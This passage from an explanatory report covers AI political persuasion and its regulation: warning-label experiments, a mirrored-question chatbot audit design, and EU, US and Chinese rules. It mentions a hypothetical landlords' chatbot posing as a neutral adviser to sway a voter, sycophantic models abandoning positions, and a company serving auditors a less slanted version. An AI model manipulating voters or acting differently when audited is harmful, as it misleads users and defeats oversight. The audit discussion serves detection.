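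These rules have gaps. A feed without profiling doesn't have to be chronological, so a platform could rank posts by overall popularity and still promote the angriest ones. The platform chooses and pays its auditor. The notice about a hidden post goes to its author, so Ruth wouldn't know that she had missed it. However, the European Commission has begun enforcing the rules. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

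### Warnings, labels and training

Users can also learn to resist persuasion, and it may not take long. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a model that was trying to change their views. Some first read a four-sentence warning that language models can sound confident when they are wrong, can be prompted to persuade, and may present only one side. On average, the warning cut the change in people's views by 48% (interval 37% to 60%).

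Without a warning, views moved by an average of roughly 8.4 points on a 0–100 scale. The warning reduced that by an average of about 2 points, or about a quarter. The 48% figure is an average of the percentage reductions in 32 separate comparisons, with different weights. The warning very probably works, but "about half" is less certain than the interval suggests.

Telling people which side the model would take had no detectable extra benefit. The warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI, but Orchinik and Rand did not test whether the warning also makes people resist accurate arguments.

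The warnings in the earlier experiments on conspiracy theories and biased autocomplete were less effective. Orchinik and Rand suggest that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs than for political attitudes. Their warning also explained how a model might mislead, which may be more useful than only telling people that it is meant to persuade them.

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) shows what can go wrong. In the experiment, ChatGPT talked with 2,144 Americans about economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, including the supposed benefits of rent control. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the opposing party. The strongest version of this message added a photo of Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

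Without a message, people's agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a 0–4 scale. Among people who read the strongest message, it fell by 0.86 points, 28% less, and 22% completely reversed their view, compared with 34% without a message. They also wrote more and argued back more, so they had not simply disengaged.

Here the chatbot had instructions to stay truthful, and the accusation of bias made its correction less persuasive. Democrats read that it leaned right and Republicans that it leaned left, and the two groups' reactions did not differ significantly. Anyone who dislikes what a chatbot says can therefore make it less persuasive by calling it biased, whether or not it is. A warning that explains how to check an answer would be safer than one that attacks the source.

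A label that says only "this is an AI" seems to have very little effect, judging by the earlier experiment that presented the AI to some people as a human expert. That was one study of conspiracy beliefs, and the result might be different for political messages. Either way, Ruth needs to know who runs the landlords' chatbot and what they want, and the label would not tell her.

Longer training may also help. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested an exercise of about 15 minutes in which people play the part of a model in training. The exercise made them less susceptible to a persuasive AI and raised their self-reported AI literacy, but the rise in literacy did not explain the lower susceptibility. A school therefore couldn't tell whether such a course had worked by asking students how much they had learned.

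### Auditing a chatbot with mirrored questions

Ruth can't detect a slant from a few answers, so someone has to ask many questions on behalf of users. Anthropic has published a test that could serve as a starting point, with 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political viewpoints across 150 topics and nine kinds of task. A Claude model grades whether both requests in a pair got answers of similar depth and quality. Mythos 5.1 passed on 98.3% of pairs without a system prompt, compared with 94.9% for Mythos 5. Because Anthropic is using its own model to grade its own models, an outside auditor should use a different grader.

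A repeated audit of Ruth's chatbot could work like this:

1. Write 400 mirrored pairs, such as a request for the best case for rent control and one for the best case against it. Add factual questions with answers that people can check. Publish some of the questions and keep the rest secret, so that a developer can't train the model to pass.
2. Put the questions to the public app from new accounts, and to the same model without the operator's system prompt. Repeat them in each language that many users speak.
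3. Hold 100 everyday conversations about subjects such as meals and sport, to catch a slant that appears where nobody asked for it.
4. Have graders judge the answers without knowing which chatbot or date they came from. People from both sides of the issue should check a sample.
5. Repeat the audit every week and after every announced update, with the same wording and the same graders. Save every answer.

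Suppose that a fair chatbot gives the landlords' side the better answer in half of the pairs. With 400 independent pairs, chance alone would produce a result between about 45% and 55% in 95 weeks out of 100:

50% ± 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) ≈ 50% ± 4.9 percentage points

An auditor who reported every result outside that range would raise two or three false alarms a year, so auditors should repeat the test after a suspicious week before publishing the result.

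The everyday conversations need similar care. If the chatbot showed its slant as rarely as the one in the basic income experiment did, in about 3.4% of conversations, 20 conversations would have only a 50% chance of containing a mention, but 100 would have a 97% chance:

1 − 0.966¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.97

Even then, the auditor would have to recognise one natural-sounding remark as part of a pattern.

The audit would also miss how a chatbot behaves when someone argues with it, because the questions are fixed. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), models playing users pushed other models over several turns and sometimes got them to abandon their positions. New accounts have no history, so the audit would miss any slant that depends on what the chatbot remembers about Ruth. A company that recognised the auditor's accounts could also give them a less slanted version of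 the chatbot.

A chatbot that invents one statistic for each side treats them equally and would pass the mirrored test, so the factual questions are needed to check accuracy. An audit of answers also can't measure whether they change anyone's vote.

### What the law prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only when three conditions are met. The technique must aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

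The landlords' chatbot might well meet the earlier conditions if it posed as a neutral adviser. The last condition, significant harm, would be difficult to meet, because it is hard to say what significant harm Ruth suffers by voting no on rent control. The harm condition is worth having because it keeps the ban from covering every pushy advert. But it also means that the ban mostly ignores harm to a person's reasoning and fits badly where a system does a small amount of harm to each of a million people.

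The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter applies only to the few companies that make the most advanced models. The code names harmful manipulation as one of four main risks to assess, and so does a template from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. This is why manipulation now appears in company frameworks that used to leave it out. But each company sets its own method and thresholds, so signing the code does not commit it to any particular limit on persuasion.

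US rules have more gaps. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but it concerns catastrophes, such as incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, so it would not cover a manipulated ballot measure. An older Californian law is closer to Ruth's situation. It forbids using a bot to mislead people about its being artificial in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The landlords could comply by adding a label, but the evidence on labels suggests that this might barely make the chatbot less persuasive.

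China regulates how platforms recommend content as well as the content itself. Its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require companies to let users turn off personalised recommendations, and forbid designs that addict users. But the rules also require companies to slant feeds by promoting "mainstream values".

### Rules that demand a slant or police one

China's 2023 measures on generative AI require public services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that endangers national unity or incites people to overthrow the state. A 2024 technical standard, TC260-003, sets a test for this. Companies need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. They also need at least 500 questions that it should answer, including some about China's political system. The model may refuse no more than 5% of these, so a company can't pass by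 having it avoid politics altogether.

The government argues that chatbots reach huge audiences and can spread rumours, hatred and false claims faster than anyone can correct them. The measures also prohibit discrimination and require steps to make answers more accurate. Most countries ban some kinds of content, and with a written standard companies at least know what they have to do.

The case against is much stronger. The state decides which political answers are acceptable and benefits from them, and users can't see what it has excluded. In the tests described in the previous section, Chinese models refused questions about Chinese politics or answered them falsely much more often than foreign models did, which is hard to reconcile with the accuracy requirement. People outside China may also get some of these slanted answers when they use an open Chinese model.

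The July 2025 US order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" restricts political slant rather than openly requiring it. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A December 2025 Reuters report, which DiGiuseppe and Robison cite, said vendors would have to measure political bias to sell to the government.

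Supporters of the order can point to several studies, also cited by DiGiuseppe and Robison, in which models' answers on US politics leaned left. A government may reasonably set terms for tools that its own staff use to deal with the public. The order also lets vendors show compliance by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations, which would help outsiders detect any kind of slant. The order does not apply to chatbots that companies sell only to private customers.

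Critics can reply that the order itself is not neutral. It singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as the ideology to keep out and names no equivalent on the right. Researchers have no agreed measure of neutrality, so a company that wants a contract has a reason to guess what the current administration would like. Developers often build many products on one model, so a change made for federal buyers could reach Ruth too.

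The US order is much narrower in scope than China's rules, because it governs what agencies may buy rather than what the public may read. Both have the weakness that the government judging the slant has an interest in the result. The disclosure part of the US order avoids much of that problem, because anyone can examine a published prompt or rerun a published test. Requiring disclosure without naming a disfavoured ideology would keep most of the benefit.

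Researchers could check both sides' claims about whether the order is changing public chatbots by putting the same mirrored questions to models released before and after July 2025, and comparing companies that sell to the US government with companies that don't. The comparison would be rough, because those companies differ in other ways, but a shift that appeared only among federal vendors would still be credible evidence that the order had an effect.
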